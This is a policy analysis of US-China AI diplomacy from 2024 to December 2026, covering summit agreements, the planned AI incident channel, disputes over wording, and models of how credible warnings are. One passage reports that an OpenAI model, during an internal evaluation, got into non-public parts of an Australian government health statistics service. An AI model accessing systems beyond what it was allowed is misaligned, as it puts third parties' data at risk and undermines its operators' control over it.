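An agreement can end after an election even if the government that made it kept every promise. In Shenzhen in November 2026, Trump told Xi that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". A new American president will take office in January 2029, less than 27 months later. When Trump spoke, his party had just lost control of Congress, where many members want stricter chip controls. The House has passed a bill that would extend export controls to remote computing, and a Senate proposal would let Congress review licenses to sell advanced AI chips to China.

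The risk that a government will abandon an agreement weakens it long before that happens. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance each quarter that one government will drop the deal and both will race. The future rewards of honesty then count for less, and the effective discount factor falls from 0.9 to 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855. The victim of a violation has four quarters to respond instead of six. If the chance is 10 percent, it has three.

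Several observers expect the present calm to be short. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *A New and Dangerous Era for US-China Ties* argues that Trump's détente probably can't last and may cause instability later. According to Cao, Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences said in June that he was "not that rosy about the future", because the structural forces behind the rivalry were still at work. Zhang said at Davos that unforeseen events make it extremely difficult for a superpower to bind itself, however carefully negotiators write the contract.

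Putting a limit into a treaty would help somewhat, since withdrawing from a treaty is more conspicuous than revoking an executive order. But the Senate's approval of the ABM Treaty did not stop President George W. Bush from withdrawing from it in 2002. An agreement may last longer if it benefits groups that any later government will want to please. George Chen of the Asia Group, a consultancy, told Ng that farm trade is easier to make progress on than AI or chip controls and could help Trump in agricultural states. Tying an AI limit to farm trade would give farmers a reason to defend it, but a dispute over soybeans could then end the AI limit too.

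## What the United States and China have agreed on AI

By December 5, 2026, the United States and China had agreed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. They had also promised to hold regular talks about AI and to set up a channel for warnings about AI incidents. Neither had accepted a limit on the AI it may build.

| Date | Step | Kind of agreement | Who announced it | State on December 5, 2026 |
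|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Talks in Geneva | Channel | Both | Lapsed after one meeting |
| November 2024 | Human control over the use of nuclear weapons | Principle | Both | No means of checking it |
| May 2026 | Decision to hold AI talks | Promised channel | Both | Talks began in September |
| September 2026 | AI dialogue | Channel | Both | No public sign of the November round |
| September 2026 | Line for AI incidents | Promised channel | Both | No public sign that it is working |
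| September 2026 | Faster work on military crisis communications | Promised channel | Both | Memorandum still unsigned when the summit ended |
| November 2026 | Human involvement in military decisions | Principle | United States only | No published text |

### Geneva and Lima, 2024

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on the risks of AI in Geneva on May 14, 2024, six months after Biden and Xi agreed to them in California. The White House National Security Council and the State Department led the American side and treated the talks as a specialized channel for managing risk. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, Beijing seems to have seen them more as a way to steady the whole relationship, like earlier talks on climate change. The Americans complained about China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about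 American restrictions on their technology. The two sides issued no joint statement.

The talks did not continue, so they did not become a channel between the two countries. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), Xiao Qian, deputy director of a security research center at Tsinghua University in Beijing, calls it remarkable that the two leading AI powers went more than two years without another official dialogue on AI.

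Biden and Xi agreed at their last meeting, in Lima on November 16, 2024, on the need to keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their published accounts of the meeting. Neither leader gave up much, since neither had an obvious reason to want a machine to start a nuclear war. The statement did not cover AI systems that advise the person who decides, so a president could keep control of the decision and still order a launch because an AI system mistook a flock of birds for missiles.

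### Beijing, May 2026

When Trump visited Beijing on May 14, 2026, he and Xi agreed to resume official talks on AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the two countries would establish a protocol for AI safety, and that they could have a "wholesome" dialogue because the United States was "in the lead", according to CNBC's *U.S. can hold AI talks with China* (2026). Five days later, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun confirmed only that the leaders had agreed to a dialogue between the two governments. He called the countries "two leading AI powers", according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

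Bessent was bargaining from strength, and his reasoning makes the talks look fragile. If American officials will talk only while they are ahead, they may stop if China catches up. Guo's wording presented the two countries as equals, and Beijing would presumably want any agreement to do the same.

Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reported that former American officials thought the talks would give Washington valuable insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. This argument for the talks is a good way to persuade a skeptical Congress, but it also gives Chinese officials a reason to say as little as possible, much as governments have refused weapons inspectors to avoid revealing too much.

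### How Xi has used the term

Xi has changed how he speaks about the Thucydides trap. In Seattle in September 2015, he said there was "no such thing", but that major countries might create such traps for themselves if they repeatedly misjudged each other. In Lima in 2024, he told Biden that the trap was not historically inevitable. In Beijing in May 2026, he asked whether China and the United States could "overcome the Thucydides Trap", according to *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). In Washington that September, he said that they could.

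He has therefore gone from denying that the trap exists to treating it as a real danger that the two countries can escape. Unlike Allison, he has never accepted that war is likely.

One criticism of Xi's framing is that it puts the burden of avoiding war on Washington. In the popular version of the Thucydides trap, the established power's fear causes war, so the obvious solution is for that power to stop being afraid and make room for the rising one. An American president who accepts this framing may look like the aggressor if he defends an ally or restricts chip sales. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* supports part of this criticism, arguing that Beijing wanted the May summit to change how the two countries describe their relationship, with an emphasis on hierarchy, status and rules of conduct, while Washington wanted deals that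 would bring benefits at home.

In the foreign ministry's published version of his question, Xi asked what both countries could do, and Allison's theory is also about both. But Xi has been less even-handed on particular disputes. In Shenzhen in November, he said that the United States should "do the right thing" on Taiwan and avoid major disruptions to the relationship, and he mentioned no similar obligation for China.

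### New York and Washington, September 2026

The AI talks began four months after the May summit, on the weekend before Xi's state visit to Washington. Economic officials meeting in New York discussed sharing information about AI risks and warning each other early of threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called the talks the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations.

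AI talks had thus moved from diplomats and security officials in 2024 to trade negotiators in 2026. Trade negotiators meet often and can offer concessions, such as lower tariffs or permission to buy chips. But they don't command armed forces or test AI models, and a quarrel over tariffs can easily interrupt their work on everything else.

Xi's visit ended on September 25. That night the White House announced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a line for reporting incidents, and the Chinese government confirmed both the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two announcements, which match almost word for word except in what they call the technology:

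| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Subject | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Communication channel | For SI incidents | For AI incidents |

These sentences are so similar that negotiators seem to have settled the wording together, but they did not put it into a joint document. The American version appeared in a White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), alongside the summit's other results. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the leaders finished their meetings without a formal AI agreement.

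The two governments also agreed to speed up work on crisis communications between their armed forces. In a one-page statement with few details, China's foreign ministry said they would sign a memorandum on this, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026). These communications could matter as much for AI as the AI dialogue, because an officer who sees a drone or a cyberattack behaving strangely will want to reach an officer on the other side rather than a trade negotiator.

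Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and calls the technology in general "super intelligence", including systems far short of the superintelligence that researchers fear. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to the new term. *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (CNA, 2026) reports that China's foreign ministry said it "respects" the change and "attaches importance" to it. But the Chinese government kept writing "AI" in its own announcements.

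This disagreement would matter much more in a treaty than in a conversation, where everyone knows what the other side means. A limit on "super intelligence" could cover every chatbot or only systems that don't exist yet, and each government would have a reason to choose the reading that restricted its rival more. Within a day of the summit, the two governments were giving different accounts of whether they had agreed on a name.

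### A channel with no known threshold

In a November speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations, Bessent said the two countries were still establishing a direct line so that either could promptly warn the other of a serious incident, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). The AI dialogue was meant to protect both countries from AI's risks and prevent misunderstandings.

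Neither government has said publicly who will staff the channel, which incidents the two sides must report or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The lack of a reporting threshold is a practical problem. In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. It is unclear whether Washington would have had to call Beijing if the model had entered a Chinese government system instead, or how soon OpenAI would have had to tell Washington.

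A warning is useful only if the other side has a reason to believe it. Suppose half of all damaging AI incidents between the two countries are accidents and half are deliberate attacks. If a government would call to deny hostile intent in both cases, the chance that the incident was an accident is still 50 percent after the call.

Now suppose the two governments agree that a warning must come within an hour and include technical details that help the victim stop the damage. An attacker would rarely send one, because it would spoil the attack. If a government sends such a warning after 60 percent of accidents but only 5 percent of attacks, the chance that an incident with a warning was an accident is

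(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.05) = 92 percent.

But silence then becomes informative too. Without a warning, the chance of an accident falls to

(0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.95) = 30 percent.

A channel that usually works well can therefore make things worse when nobody answers. If the office is badly staffed, or the company responsible is slow to report what happened, the victim may mistake an accident for an attack. Christopher LaRoche raises a similar concern in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. According to EconoTimes, he argues that the two countries lack shared criteria for when to give notice and a common understanding of how to respond, so one of them could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

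LaRoche cites the Cold War crisis contacts between Washington and Moscow as an example. The memorandum that set up their direct line, signed on June 20, 1963, specified the equipment and the cable route, and the line opened 71 days later, on August 30. By December 5, 2026, 71 days after the Washington summit ended, neither government appears to have announced that the AI channel was open. The comparison is a little unfair, because leaders could use the line to Moscow for whatever they thought urgent, so the two governments did not need to define an incident.

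### Shenzhen, November 2026

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He called this one of the main achievements of Trump's trip, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

Bessent gave more than one version of the agreement in the same interview. The first covered any military decision, but he later said that AI should not be autonomous in "major" military actions and that no major operation should begin without a human involved. Many warships, for example, carry guns that can shoot down an incoming missile without waiting for an order, because a crew may have only seconds to react. If AI controlled such a gun, the first version would forbid its automatic mode, but the later ones probably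 would not. Requiring human "involvement" may also be weaker than requiring human control.

Beijing has not publicly confirmed any of these versions. China's English account of the meeting, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), quotes Xi as saying that the two countries should work together to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. The account presents this as Xi's proposal, not as an agreement. Neither it nor Xinhua's longer Chinese account mentions military decisions. The Chinese account describes Trump as wanting more cooperation on farm products, energy and "super intelligence", while Xi speaks of "artificial intelligence".

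No agreed text appears to be public, and Chinese officials seem to have neither endorsed nor disputed Bessent's account. Governments often leave things out of their summaries of a meeting, so this silence isn't a denial. Bessent's account is plausible because the principle is close to what both countries had said before. In a 2021 position paper on military AI, China called for weapons to remain under human control, and a Pentagon directive revised in 2023 requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

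For the same reason, the principle may change very little. Both governments published the Lima statement, whereas the Shenzhen statement, which covers far more weapons, rests on the word of one official from one side. Bessent himself seems to have expected it to have no effect on the race. He said it had nothing to do with competition, and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead as the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models.

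The only firm result Xinhua reports is an agreement to write an action plan for "a constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability". After three summits, the two governments had left that phrase to be defined later.

### The November round

The simplest test of what the two governments agreed in Washington is whether their AI dialogue met again in November. Both had publicly named that month, and Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reported that "the next round" was expected then. According to EconoTimes, the governments had still announced no date on November 17. On November 24, Caixin published an opinion article by Gilad Abiri on what the two sides should discuss next, and the magazine still described the round as due that month. As of December 5, neither government appears to have said that the round took place.

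The two sides may have met quietly, counted the leaders' conversation in Shenzhen as the exchange, or simply been late. A short delay would be normal in diplomacy, but a secret meeting would do much less than a public one to show that the September promises still hold.

The two sides may also have had trouble agreeing on what to discuss. Before the Shenzhen summit, Bessent said he expected the talks to cover pre-release checks on advanced systems and human authority over consequential decisions. China's public summary listed neither. Abiri also thinks the next subject worth discussing is what developers must do before releasing a system. Agreeing on this would be a step towards a real limit, because each government would have to impose rules on its own companies.

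Neither government seems to have issued anything further on AI in the first days of December. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in the middle of the month, at a Miami summit of the G20 group of large economies. Reuters, in the report AsiaOne published, expected them to discuss tariffs and the trade truce. Bessent said he was approaching the meeting with "a very realistic point of view".

### Whether talking is progress

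Supporters of the talks think regular contact is valuable even before the two countries sign anything. Wang Zichen, of the Center for China and Globalization in Beijing, told the Associated Press that the personal diplomacy between Trump and Xi was important, but that he saw the September agreements as an effort to make stability more durable through working-level contacts and crisis management. That would be a change from the spring, when China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in an account published after the May summit, described the relationship as anchored by the two presidents, who had by then met twice and spoken five times by telephone since Trump returned to office.

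In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren suggest a model for making such contacts last. Since 1998 the American and Chinese militaries have had a consultative agreement under which officers discuss dangerous encounters at sea and in the air. Godek and Elmgren conclude from such arrangements that talks survive if meetings are regular, the subject stays narrow and each side sees some practical or strategic value in attending. Kyle Chan of Brookings would also start small, with exchanges of nonsensitive technical information, though he warns that distrust could hinder even that.

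The maritime talks also show how such a channel can fail. China canceled them in August 2022, after Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, and they did not resume until April 2024. In February 2023, when an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defense ministers and China refused. Beijing has treated communication as a favor it can withdraw to show displeasure, so a channel may close in the kind of crisis the two countries created it to handle. Still, the maritime talks did resume, while the 2024 AI talks have not resumed in their original form.

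Skeptics point to unclear responsibility within both governments. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, at least nine American agencies help oversee advanced AI, but none is clearly in charge of testing models, deciding on their release or talking with China about risk. A June 2026 executive order began to create a classified process for evaluating what models can do in cyberattacks, but companies take part voluntarily and agencies are competing to run it. China has a similar problem with its ministries, security services and armed forces. Without a responsible office, even two sincere presidents may find it hard to put their promises into regular practice.

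But both governments have run arms control or climate talks through rival agencies before, and they usually settled who was in charge once a president cared enough about the result. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, specialists assessing the May summit considered the promise of the new channels uncertain, and it still is. Kevin Allison of CEPA expected the September summit to produce little more than a hotline or further talks, and he was about right.

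The two governments may also want different things from the dialogue. Bessent speaks mostly of risks and incidents, while The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026) reports that Beijing has called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI. That fits with China wanting more access to technology, which the United States is trying to restrict. Talks about "risks and benefits" can give each side some of what it wants, but a cap would force them to choose between the two.

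### Trust and enforcement

None of the steps the two countries have taken since 2024 has required either to give up a model, a chip or a weapon. A government that intended to race the other on AI could have taken all of them, so they are weak evidence of trust. They are somewhat better evidence that both governments fear accidents and misunderstandings, since each has agreed to hear about the other's failures and, at least in principle, to admit its own.

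There are also no penalties for breaking the promises. If Washington didn't report a serious incident, Beijing could stop reporting its own, but both would then be less safe. Holding the AI talks within the trade consultations gives each side a little more leverage, since it could respond by withholding concessions on tariffs or soybeans. But either government can also suspend the AI talks to protest against something unrelated. Three days before the leaders met in Shenzhen, the United States tightened its chip controls. There is no public evidence that this delayed the November round, but a dispute like this could delay talks.
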